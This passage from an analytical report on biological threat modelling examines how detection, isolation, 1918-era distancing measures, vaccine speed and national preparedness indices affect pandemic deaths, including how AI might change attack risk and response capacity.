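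Liu and colleagues conclude that better detection systems would not have changed the course of COVID-19. Hospital testing might have detected the outbreak three days earlier, which would have reduced infections by a third. Another 32 days passed between the first report in Wuhan and the WHO's declaration of an international emergency, long enough for infections to grow 80-fold if they doubled every five days. Some countries acted before the declaration and others long after it, so the 80-fold figure shows only how much a faster response could have mattered.

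The value of an earlier alarm depends on what prompts officials to act. If they always respond three weeks after an alarm, detecting an outbreak a week earlier brings controls a week earlier, but if they wait until hospitals are full, controls start no sooner. Most governments probably fall somewhere between the two, and a modeller who assumes that every day gained in detection brings controls a day earlier is assuming a fixed response time. In the five-country study, officials took some action within a day in 80% of events but completed the early response on time in only 49%, which suggests that poor preparation was a bigger problem than reluctance to act.

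Bochner and colleagues describe a cheap way to respond faster once an outbreak is detected. When Nigeria set up a fund that could pay for outbreak investigations immediately, the median time to respond fell from six days to two. That four-day gain is slightly more than hospital testing would have gained in Wuhan.

### The price of false alarms

A more sensitive system also raises more false alarms. Suppose 500 sites each run one test a week, and one test in a thousand wrongly signals a new virus. Officials would receive about 26 false alarms a year. If a real epidemic occurred once in ten years, they would investigate about 260 false alarms for each true one, and might well have stopped responding to alarms by the time it came.

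The usual remedy for false alarms is to ask for confirmation. If officials acted only when the next week's sample was also positive, and errors in the two samples were unrelated, there would be one false alarm about every 38 years. During the extra week, infections that double every five days would grow 2.6-fold. In practice, a second test removes fewer errors than this calculation suggests, because errors can repeat, for example when a harmless relative of a dangerous virus stays in the sewers.

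Laboratories can also require more evidence from each sample. Grimm and colleagues considered thresholds from 10 to 1,000 viral fragments. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 requires either ten times as much sequencing or an outbreak ten times as large. The larger outbreak would take about 17 more days of growth.

Even a correct alarm may not tell officials how serious an outbreak is. Thailand's health services dealt with about 80 events a month, and no government can treat each one as the start of a pandemic. Liu and colleagues point out that wastewater shows that a virus is spreading but not how ill it makes people, whereas a hospital patient is evidence of both. If officials wait for severe cases before closing anything, a positive sewage sample gives them time to prepare tests and beds, but the virus keeps spreading.

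## How response capacity changes the outcome

Even with a timely warning, officials need the means to respond, and those means have to work against the disease. Response capacity can lower a threat model's estimate of expected deaths in three ways. Containment can keep a release from becoming an epidemic. If that fails, vaccines, hospital care and limits on contact can reduce the number of deaths. Fewer people may also attempt an attack if they expect the outbreak to fail. Halving the chance of an epidemic, the deaths per epidemic and the number of attempts would cut expected deaths to an eighth. Epidemiologists have studied containment and death tolls for decades, but there is almost no evidence on whether a good response discourages attackers.

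### When isolating the sick is enough

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when health workers can stop a disease without vaccines or drugs, by isolating people who fall ill and quarantining their contacts. They showed that the answer depends as much on when people become infectious as on how many others they infect. Isolation begins when somebody notices symptoms, so it can't undo infections that the person has already passed on. If everyone goes into isolation at the first symptom and infects nobody afterwards:

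remaining reproduction number = R0 × share of infections passed on before symptoms

The share includes infections from people who never develop symptoms. An outbreak shrinks if the share is smaller than 1/R0, because R0 times the share is then below one.

For SARS, which spread internationally in 2003, Fraser and colleagues put R0 between 2 and 4 and the share of transmission from people without symptoms below 11%. With an R0 of 3 and a share of 10%, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms appear would cut the reproduction number to 0.3, so ten patients would infect three people, and those three would infect about one. SARS patients carried the most virus five to ten days after falling ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. The disease killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it.

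COVID-19 began with a similar R0, which *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) puts at about 2.79. At that R0, isolating every patient at the first symptom could have stopped the outbreak only if less than 36% of transmission happened before symptoms. If the share was 45%, for example, isolation would reduce the reproduction number only to 1.26, and the outbreak would keep growing. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a 2026 review by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, gives the large share of spread from people without symptoms as a key reason why COVID-19 still circulates and SARS does not.

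Isolation is never perfect in practice. If hospitals prevented only three quarters of the infections that SARS patients would cause after falling ill, the reproduction number would rise from 0.3 under perfect isolation to 0.98, just below the threshold of 1 needed for an outbreak to shrink. Delays between the first symptom and isolation have a similar effect, because patients can infect others in the meantime. In Hong Kong, these delays were long at first and shortened as public announcements urged people to seek care early.

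Health workers can make up for some of this by tracing contacts and quarantining them before they fall ill. This may be necessary even when most patients are isolated. In *Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain*, isolating 90% of patients leaves a reproduction number of exactly one, so the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks until tracing or vaccination lowers that number.

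Tracing has to be fast, though, and early work on COVID-19 was discouraging. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a model in which tracing and isolation stopped a disease with an R0 above 2.5 only when less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. Fraser's condition would allow up to 40% at an R0 of 2.5. The results are compatible because Fraser and colleagues calculated the best that isolation could do, while the later model included delays and defined success as control within three months. Using the 40% as a forecast in a threat model would therefore mean assuming that the health service makes no mistakes.

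The share of infections that occur before symptoms is also easy to measure wrongly. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that as hospitals isolate patients better, people with few symptoms account for more of the remaining infections. In the SARS example, when isolation is 90% effective, each patient causes 0.3 infections before symptoms and 0.27 afterwards, so the share rises from 10% to 53%. Someone who measured 53% during the response and multiplied it by an R0 of 3 would get 1.6 and conclude that isolation was failing, when it had reduced the reproduction number to 0.57.

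Thompson and colleagues call the condition a useful rule of thumb but list many factors it omits. For example, tracers have less time when a disease spreads fast, mass testing can find infected people who feel well, and in many outbreaks a few people or events cause most of the infections. They also warn that "under control" can mean that the disease has gone from an area, that its reproduction number is below one, or that hospitals can cope. Righetti's model uses another definition and counts an epidemic only if more than 10,000 people die. Under that definition, a country that held deaths to 9,000 would have prevented take-off even if the virus kept circulating.

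### What early measures achieved in 1918

When isolating the sick isn't enough, governments can reduce contact among everyone else. The best natural experiment is the 1918 influenza, which reached American cities within weeks of one another. Most cities closed schools and banned public gatherings, some much earlier than others, and none had an effective vaccine.

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, compared 17 cities. Those that acted early had peak death rates about 50% lower, according to the summary in *Do COVID-19 containment measures work?* Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, used a model to estimate that the four most successful cities, San Francisco, St Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City, cut transmission by up to 30–50%. They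 estimated a smaller reduction in deaths, 10–30% according to *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*, and thought that most cities had acted too late or stopped too early.

A city could halve its peak and still prevent far fewer than half the deaths because its measures were temporary. American cities mostly kept them for two to eight weeks, according to *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, and those that relaxed early often had a second wave among people who had not been infected in the first. Temporary measures can still prevent some infections permanently. With a reproduction number of 2, an epidemic stops growing once half the population is immune, but so many people are infectious by then that it eventually infects about 80%. Well-timed measures could in theory keep the total infected near 50%, preventing almost two fifths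 of all infections without a vaccine.

The largest of these early comparisons, *Nonpharmaceutical interventions implemented by US cities during the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (Markel and colleagues, 2007), covered 43 cities. It found that cities that acted quickly and combined several measures generally had lower peaks and fewer deaths overall, according to CIDRAP News' *Study says nondrug measures helped in 1918 flu pandemic* (2007). But some of its dates may be wrong. It lists Chicago among the first cities to act. *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* cites the city's own health report to argue that Chicago's main measure came three weeks later, around the day when deaths peaked.

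Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, noted that cities with many deaths had more reason to order closures, which can hide the benefit of useful measures. To get round this, he compared 45 cities by their distance from Boston. The deadly autumn wave began around Boston, so cities further away had more time to prepare and generally kept measures for longer. The comparison should therefore separate the effect of the measures from the effect of deaths on policy, provided that distance did not change the death rate in some other way.

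Barro found that longer measures clearly flattened the epidemic. In the average city, deaths in the worst week were 4.6 times the weekly average. An extra 47 days of measures, counting school closures, bans on gatherings and quarantine separately, lowered that ratio by about 1.1. It lowered total deaths by only about 8%, which was not statistically significant. He suggests that measures lasting about a month each may have delayed deaths more than they prevented them.

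Barro's estimate is closer to Bootsma and Ferguson's than this conclusion implies, and the disagreement between the two studies is mainly about how certain a modest benefit is. About 0.52% of people in the average city died. Extending Barro's estimate linearly to a city with no measures gives about 0.60%, so the average city's measures would have prevented 13% of deaths, which is within Bootsma and Ferguson's 10–30% range. However, the data can't rule out no effect, and Barro's method was statistically weaker for total deaths than for the peak.

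The 1918 studies also leave open how the measures worked. Bootsma and Ferguson found that people cut their own contacts when deaths were high, so some of the benefit may have come from fear. Hatchett answered a similar point in CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* by saying that the outcome matters more than the cause. That is a reasonable view for a mayor, but a threat modeller needs to know how much of the benefit would occur without official measures. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* suggests that isolation saved lives mainly by protecting flu patients from bacteria that caused fatal pneumonia. If so, the benefit might be much smaller for a disease that kills without a secondary bacterial infection, or in a country with plenty of antibiotics.

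The first COVID-19 wave offers a weaker comparison. New York, Florida, Texas and California adopted very similar measures in 2020, though with different timing and strictness, so they differed less from one another than American cities did in 1918.

### Whether a vaccine arrives in time

COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021 alone, according to Gopal and colleagues, who put total deaths by the end of 2022 at about 20 million. Without vaccines, the toll might have been roughly twice as high. The vaccines saved this many lives even though developing them and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. In the next pandemic, the US government aims to make vaccines widely available to its residents within 130 days of sequencing a new virus.

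Gopal and colleagues doubt that even this would be fast enough, because the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing. They conclude that countries can't rely on vaccines against a severe, fast-spreading disease. The example shows that a vaccine can arrive too late, but Omicron spread after most governments had relaxed their measures. It was also much milder than the diseases Gopal and colleagues have in mind, and people would probably avoid one another far more if the danger were greater.

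How much a faster vaccine helps depends on how quickly infections spread before it arrives. The table starts from the 3,400 infections in Wuhan when doctors first reported COVID-19 and applies different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Infections after 130 days | Infections after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Most of the world | Most of the world |
| 10 days | 28 million | Most of the world |
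| 20 days | 310,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 40 days | 32,000 | 1.9 million |

If nobody slows the disease, both vaccines come too late for most people. If other measures lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, the faster vaccine arrives before more than a billion people have been infected. The benefit of the faster vaccine shrinks again when those measures work very well, and if they keep the reproduction number below one, the outbreak ends without a vaccine.

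A fast vaccine and early distancing measures increase each other's value. The infections that American cities put off in 1918 mostly came later, because there was still no effective vaccine when the measures ended. With a vaccine on the way, the same delay could prevent deaths rather than postpone them. A model that adds up separate estimates of the two benefits would underestimate their combined effect.

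The calculation assumes that the vaccine works and that the doubling time stays constant. It also assumes that everyone gets the vaccine on the same day, although COVID-19 vaccines took months to reach people even in rich countries. A 130-day goal for American residents doesn't specify when people elsewhere would get a dose.

### The six-part model with a better response

In Righetti's model, a suitable virus has an 80% chance of spreading despite countermeasures. Halving that figure in his AI scenario would lower the chance of an epidemic from 1.05% a year to about 0.53%, which is still three and a half times today's 0.15%.

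To cancel the sevenfold rise, the product of the chance of take-off and the deaths per epidemic would have to fall to a seventh of its present value. The table shows several ways this could happen.

| | Chance that a suitable virus spreads | Deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's values | 80% | 2.5 million |
| Better containment only | 11% | 2.5 million |
| Fewer deaths only | 80% | 360,000 |
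| Both, in equal proportion | 30% | 940,000 |
| Spread halved, the rest from fewer deaths | 40% | 710,000 |

Public health measures in 1918 prevented perhaps 10–30% of deaths, and vaccines about halved the death toll of COVID-19. A modeller can't subtract those benefits in full from a toll of 2.5 million, because that figure already reflects some modern medicine and distancing.

A better response lowers the risk with and without AI by the same proportion, so the risk with AI remains seven times as high. On Righetti's median figures, halving the risk would save 1,000 lives a year today and 7,000 in the AI scenario. The same investment in response would therefore save more lives if AI makes attacks more likely, even though it doesn't prevent them.

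This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much any programme would lower the 80%. The sevenfold increase is also uncertain, so the improvement needed to cancel it could range from less than threefold to 19-fold. If AI also helped to find a more dangerous virus, expected deaths would rise 26-fold, and cancelling that increase would require a 26-fold improvement.

Fraser's condition suggests another reason for caution. Suppose the 80% is an average of two equally likely kinds of disease. The first spreads despite countermeasures 60% of the time, and the second always does, because people pass it on before they feel ill. Perfect isolation and tracing might end every outbreak of the first kind but none of the second. The average would then fall only to 50%, and more spending on isolation and tracing wouldn't lower it further. Masks, ventilation or a vaccine might still help,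 because they don't depend on noticing who is sick.

The model also understates the benefit of response capacity, because hospitals, laboratories and vaccine factories help against natural epidemics too. Fan and colleagues' rough estimate is 720,000 expected deaths a year from pandemic influenza, while Righetti's point values imply 28,000 from attacks in the AI scenario. A programme that cut both by a tenth would save about 72,000 lives a year from influenza and 2,800 from attacks. A government could therefore justify the spending even if it thought the threat from AI was exaggerated.

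### Whether preparedness deters attackers

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, argue that preparedness could also reduce the number of attacks. Traditional deterrence threatens to punish attackers or tries to deny them the means to attack or the result they want. They think both approaches are weak against biological weapons, because skills are spreading and investigators may take a long time to identify the attacker. They propose "deterrence by resilience". If a country detects outbreaks early, limits the damage and recovers quickly, adversaries should lose confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring strategic benefit.

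The reasoning is plausible for a government that wants to weaken a rival. It would have little reason to launch an attack that achieves little and might still be traced, and a contagious disease could spread back into its own country. The approach differs less from traditional deterrence than its new name suggests, since Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define deterrence by denial as including steps that stop an adversary from achieving its objectives. They add a much longer list of such steps, from wastewater monitoring to clinical trials and drug supply chains.

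The argument applies much less clearly to the lone attackers in Righetti's model. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues acknowledge that perpetrators may be non-state actors or states willing to take great risks. An attacker who wants attention could get it from an outbreak that kills 50 people. Righetti notes that someone might choose an epidemic weapon because it is new and shocking. A country's preparations can also discourage only attackers who know about them and believe they work.

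There is some reason to expect an effect even here. Righetti thinks that people are less willing to spend a year on a project with a 1% chance of success than three months on one with a 20% chance, so he doubles novices' willingness in the AI scenario. If a strong response made the effort look pointless again and cancelled that doubling, the risk in the scenario would fall by about two fifths. But his example uses the odds of making the virus, which an attacker would learn about directly from failed experiments. Someone absorbed in the laboratory work may never consider whether a city could contain the outbreak afterwards.

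Neither side has data on deterrence, because attacks are so rare that nobody could tell whether a new vaccine factory had prevented one, and a person who gave up the idea would leave no record. A cautious modeller would count the effect of response capacity on whether an epidemic takes off and how many people die, and treat any effect on the number of attempts as a possible bonus. There would be more reason to give deterrence a separate value in a model that included states as attackers. Even then, some of those deterred might turn to another weapon, so attempts to start an epidemic could fall by more than violence overall.

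### If essential services fail

All of these estimates assume that society keeps working during the epidemic, but Gopal and colleagues argue that a very deadly disease that spreads easily could bring down whole societies. A lockdown depends on people who still go out to deliver food, run water and power systems, and police the streets. If too many of them die, fall ill or refuse to work, households run short of food or water and have to leave home to look for it, which spreads the disease and disrupts services further.

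Fear alone could start the process, because essential workers might reasonably stay at home if they thought they could infect their families with a fatal disease, even when the real risk was low and cases were falling. Accurate and trusted information would then be as important as medical care, and a model that counted only infections would not predict the failure.

Their main remedy is much better protective equipment for essential workers, kept ready in advance. They cite tests in which ordinary N95 masks blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when people wore them correctly, and less when they wore them loosely. Even a small daily risk accumulates over a long epidemic, so the last few per cent of protection matter. For example, an unprotected worker with a 2% chance of infection each day would have an 87% chance of being infected within 100 days. Protection that cut the daily risk by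 90% would lower that to 18%, and protection that cut it by 99% would lower it to 2%. These figures are only illustrative, because blocking 90% of particles may not reduce infections by exactly 90%.

Gopal and colleagues describe how a collapse could happen but don't show how likely it is. They don't say what share of workers would have to be absent for a power grid or food supply to fail, and no modern pandemic has caused a collapse of this kind. The 1918 influenza killed about 2% of the world's population, by Barro's figures. Industrial societies survived it, but they depended less on electricity and long supply chains than countries do now. During COVID-19, services mostly continued even though essential workers caught the disease at high rates, but it killed only about 0.25% of people worldwide. Neither pandemic is a good test of how societies would cope with a disease that killed a large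 share of the people it infected.

Even a small chance of collapse could substantially raise the average death toll in a threat model. If one epidemic in a thousand led to a collapse that killed a billion people, the average would rise by a million, from 2.5 million to 3.5 million. The range in Righetti's main scenarios stops at 10 million deaths, so it excludes such a collapse. Preventing one would depend less on hospitals than on wider societal resilience, such as food stocks, spare staff at power stations and protective equipment that workers trust.

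### What AI does for defenders

Righetti's main AI scenario raises attackers' abilities but leaves the chance that an epidemic takes off and the death toll unchanged. It therefore assumes that the same AI systems don't help defenders. That assumption is suitable for calculating the risk before any safeguards, but it probably overstates AI's net effect. If AI also cut deaths per epidemic by a fifth, expected deaths would rise 5.6-fold instead of sevenfold.

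There is some reason to expect AI to help with the response to an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point to AI tools that predict protein structures and design new proteins, which help in developing drugs and vaccines. They also write that AI agents are beginning to shorten research that used to take decades, but they cite a company's announcement of its own system. That announcement does not show that AI has brought a vaccine or treatment to patients sooner during an outbreak.

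Faster vaccine design would shorten only part of the process. Suppose design took 60 of the 586 days between sequencing the COVID-19 virus and vaccinating a billion people, and AI made it ten times faster. That would save 54 days, or 9% of the total. The saving would still be valuable if other measures were holding the doubling time at 20 days, because there would be about 15% as many infections when vaccination began as without the saving.

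The remaining time is harder to shorten with software. Researchers have to give a vaccine to volunteers and wait to see whether it protects them or causes side effects. Factories need equipment, ingredients and trained staff, and health services have to deliver the doses. Gopal and colleagues argue that production and distribution would be too slow against a very contagious respiratory disease even if scientists could reliably develop a vaccine for every new virus.

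Many of the Belfer Center's proposals address these later stages. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want an emergency authority for clinical trials, and they want major hospitals to keep trial teams and contracts ready. They also propose a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in a crisis, modelled on an arrangement that gives the American military access to commercial airliners. AI might help to choose trial sites or find faults in production, but it can't make up for a lack of factories. Defenders may need years of spending before faster design work gets products to patients any sooner, while an attacker can use a new chatbot on the day it comes out.

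## Measuring a society's capacity, and whether the measures predict outcomes

Righetti's model uses the same chance of failed containment for every country. To give each country its own value, a modeller needs a measure of response capacity that predicts outcomes in a real epidemic. Two ratings cover much of the world, and COVID-19 tested both.

### How the ratings work

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, published the first edition in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It had 140 questions, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. Five categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick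 and keeping international commitments. The sixth, "risk environment", covers background conditions such as effective government, inequality and infrastructure.

The index's answers come from public information, so it can miss a capacity that nobody has written about. Its weights are also a matter of judgement. In the prevention category, for example, immunisation counts for 19.5% and laboratory safety for 16.1%. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) describes the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to predict how a country would respond in a crisis.

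A country can have the resources to respond to an outbreak and still fail to use them. In the 2019 Global Health Security Index, the United States scored highest in the world both overall (83.5) and for detection (98.2), but a few months later its regulators delayed COVID-19 testing.

The WHO created the other rating, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), after the West African Ebola epidemic. It is voluntary and covers 19 core capacities required by the International Health Regulations, the main international rules on outbreaks. More than 100 countries have taken part. The JEE is meant to help a government find gaps and plan how to fill them. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) notes that the JEE's designers did not intend it for comparing countries.

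The two ratings agree closely. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. If one rating doesn't predict deaths, the other probably doesn't either.

### The first results pointed the wrong way

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020. It gave the four rankings equal weight and compared the result with each country's place in the GHS Index. The correlation was −0.41, so better-rated countries tended to do worse. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands, second and third in the index, came 35th and 36th. New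 Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first of the 36.

Some of the data must be wrong. New Zealand's recovery rate is given as 124%, while the British and Dutch rates are below 1%, although most patients in both countries survived. Correcting these figures would not show that the index predicts outcomes, because Britain and the Netherlands also had some of the highest death rates in the group.

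Haider and colleagues found a weaker relationship in the same direction across a wider set of countries. In the first half of 2020, the correlation with deaths per million was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. Preparedness is unlikely to have caused the extra deaths, and three other explanations are more plausible.

Well-prepared countries count their dead better. Suppose two countries each lose 2,000 people per million, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other records 5%. The official figures would be 1,800 and 100 per million, so the country with the better records would look 18 times as deadly. Such gaps are realistic, since Ledesma and colleagues cite research in which countries with weak surveillance often recorded only one in every 50 or 100 COVID-19 deaths.

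Highly rated countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus reached many of them earlier. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the strange result to these differences and to misclassified deaths.

The correlation between the index and deaths per person can change sign depending on when it is measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic across the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-rated countries tended to have fewer deaths. The results from spring 2020 therefore reflect where the virus struck first more than how well countries coped.

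### What changes when the deaths are corrected

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, compares countries' death rates 300 days after their first case, adjusting for income, and applies the corrections one at a time. In the reported figures, countries with a 10% higher GHS score had 3% more deaths. They had 7% fewer after a correction for missing deaths, and 10% fewer after a further correction for age. The last estimate has a 95% interval from 19% fewer to no difference, so the link is in the expected direction but barely distinguishable from chance.

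Ledesma and colleagues made similar corrections for 183 countries. They divided each country's estimated excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for that age. For example, two countries might each have had 100,000 excess deaths. If American rates would have produced 50,000 deaths in the younger country and 125,000 in the older one, their ratios would be 2 and 0.8, meaning the younger country did worse.

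The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 with the corrected ratio. After an adjustment for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (the world average ratio was 1.79). The United States remained an exception, with the top score but a worse ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries.

This is the strongest evidence for the index, but it depends on whose death estimates are right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. In poorly rated countries, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Few of these countries have reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models.

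Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two groups rely too much on reported deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as were officially reported. This is a fair argument for higher estimates in general. But if a model uses poverty or weak health care to predict missing deaths, its results will partly match a preparedness index by construction.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Because the study tested 57 relationships, about three would have passed the usual 5% test by chance. Ledesma and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold, a p-value of 0.0009. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed.) After the income adjustment, the overall score has a p-value of 0.0015, which narrowly misses that threshold. Of the six categories, only the risk environment passes,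 and it is also the only one whose link holds with the other death estimates. This category mostly measures how well a country is governed, rather than its laboratories and hospitals.

Three of the eight authors worked for NTI, which helps to produce the index. The paper reported the unfavourable results openly, but it also concluded that preparing for pandemics is effective in reducing deaths. A comparison of countries at one point in time can't establish that, because well-prepared countries differ from others in many other ways.

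### Trust, corruption and wealth

Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME's estimates, for 177 countries up to September 2021, and found no meaningful link between either rating and how many people caught COVID-19 or what share of infected people died. They studied the two outcomes separately because a country might be good at preventing infections and bad at treating patients, or the reverse. Before looking for a link, they adjusted for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as age, income and altitude. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences in fatality.

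The best predictors of low infection rates were high trust in other people, high trust in government, and low corruption. None of these predicted the share of infected people who died. This pattern makes sense if trust works mainly by changing what people do before they fall ill. People may be more willing to stay at home or get vaccinated if they expect others to do the same, and vaccine coverage was higher where trust was higher.

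Bollyky and colleagues calculate that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, the world would have had 40% fewer infections (95% interval 24–51%). The figure for trust in government is 13% (6–18%). Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which the study was not designed to test. Low trust between people often goes with inequality and corruption, and either could have made people more exposed to the virus. A public information campaign that raised trust but left people in crowded housing and insecure jobs might reduce infections by much less than 40%.

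Ledesma and colleagues found a link between the GHS Index and deaths, but Bollyky and colleagues did not. Both large studies took their death estimates from the same source, so the source can't explain the difference. It may instead reflect method, because Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for more differences between countries. They also analysed infections and fatality separately, and a modest link with total deaths could be too weak to detect in either one. The findings on public attitudes are more alike, as Ledesma and colleagues also found fewer deaths where the public had more confidence in government.

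*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the dispute over modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher GHS scores had lower excess mortality. But when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years.

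Similarly, children with bigger feet read better across a whole school because they are older, but the link mostly disappears among children of the same age. The GHS Index may likewise distinguish rich, stable countries from poorer ones without showing which of two rich countries would cope better. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer countries in each group, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. The poorest countries are mostly missing because they lack complete death records.

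PHCC, a New Zealand public health briefing, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in places that are not islands, but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. An island can keep a virus out by closing its border. That advantage would be much smaller if an attacker released the virus inside the country, so New Zealand's success against COVID-19 may overstate how well it would handle an attack.

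These results leave a threat model with a wide range of possible values for how much a higher GHS score reduces deaths. The average score in 2021 was about 45 worldwide and 66 in high-income countries, a gap of roughly 20 points. On Ledesma and colleagues' main estimate, 20 extra points would lower the death ratio by 0.84, nearly half the world average. With the WHO's estimates, they would not lower it at all. A modeller could reasonably use the scores to assume somewhat higher deaths in poor countries than in rich ones, but has little basis for using a five-point difference to rank Britain and Canada.

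### Adapting resilience measures to AI

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that assessments of AI risk should cover the society where a system is used as well as the system's abilities. They borrow from research on natural disasters and infrastructure, where analysts use measurable indicators to stand in for qualities such as resilience. The framework has three components, and a trial version covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological attacks. The table gives a biological example of each component, with what the trial found for Australia.

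| Component | What it covers | Example indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm | Hospital beds | 2.5 per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | Means to respond and recover straight after a shock | Medical stockpiles and supplies | 61.1% on the GHS Index, 15th in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term policies that reduce the risk or its effects | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No legal requirement |

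The trial produced sensible suggestions, such as larger stockpiles and screening of DNA orders. But Gandhi and colleagues could not tell whether Australia is resilient enough, because they had not defined an adequate level or collected the same data for other countries. A high rank doesn't show that a country's capacity is adequate either. Australia ranked second in the world on the GHS indicator for oversight of risky research with a score of only 50%. Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score and describe their choice of indicators as provisional.

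Nobody has yet shown that the framework predicts how much harm an AI-enabled attack would do. Much of the Australian data comes from the GHS Index, so the dispute over whether that index predicts deaths also applies to the framework. Some other entries are even weaker. One is based on a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had held chemical or biological training in the past year. Another is a B-minus grade, attributed to "CLAUDE", for how well the country's emergency plan meets a NATO standard.

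A threat modeller would also have to treat the components of vulnerability separately. The presence of extremist groups affects the number of attempted attacks, the availability of weapons materials affects whether they succeed, and the number of hospital beds affects how many people die. If a single score combined these, a country with many extremists and excellent hospitals could look the same as one with few extremists and poor hospitals, though the two would need very different policies. Gandhi and colleagues chose not to combine the indicators, which is an advantage for threat modelling.

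Any such assessment can also go out of date quickly. In 2023, armed forces seized Sudan's national public health laboratory, which held live samples of cholera, polio and measles, according to Think Global Health. A score based on documents from 2022 would still have counted the laboratory as working.

### What an exercise can reveal

In a tabletop exercise, officials and experts talk through an invented crisis. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes one that NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran in February 2025 with 14 participants from government, industry and research. In the scenario, an extremist group with trained virologists and plenty of money poses as a biotechnology company, uses biological design tools to alter a virus, and releases it. The scenario has three stages.

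| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Deaths as a share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5% |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7% |
| 14 August 2027 | 857 million | 60 million | 7.0% |

Cases double about every ten days between the first two dates, which is plausible. Vaccine distribution starts only at the last stage, 13 months after the first, even though AI has sped up the vaccine's development. The death toll is 24 times the average in Righetti's main scenarios. On the curve Marani and colleagues fitted to past epidemics, only about 1% of epidemics above their threshold are as intense as this one.

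The designers decided that the group would succeed, that the virus would spread and that the vaccine would take more than a year, and consultants at Deloitte built the model behind the case counts, so none of these numbers is a finding. Because the catastrophe was scripted, the exercise can't show how likely one is. Adding details to a scenario makes it more convincing to an audience but less likely to happen exactly as described. For example, if the scenario needed six independent events to go the attackers' way, and each had a one-in-three chance, the chance of all six happening would be one in 729.

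The first finding that Severance and colleagues list is that the scenario is plausible and that specialists find it deeply concerning. This is expert opinion, and it is weaker evidence than a forecast because nobody had to give a number. The organisers also chose the scenario and the participants. Because the fictional attackers are wealthy specialists, the exercise is about increasing the maximum harm attackers could cause, and it has little bearing on what AI does for novices.

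Exercises are better at exposing gaps in organisation. The Munich discussion led to the conclusion that governments need an official international forum to assess and coordinate on risks from AI and biology. Anyone can check whether such a forum exists without judging how likely the scenario is. The exercise was less useful as a test of response capacity, because most of its recommendations are about preventing misuse of AI tools and only one in four is about using AI to improve preparedness.

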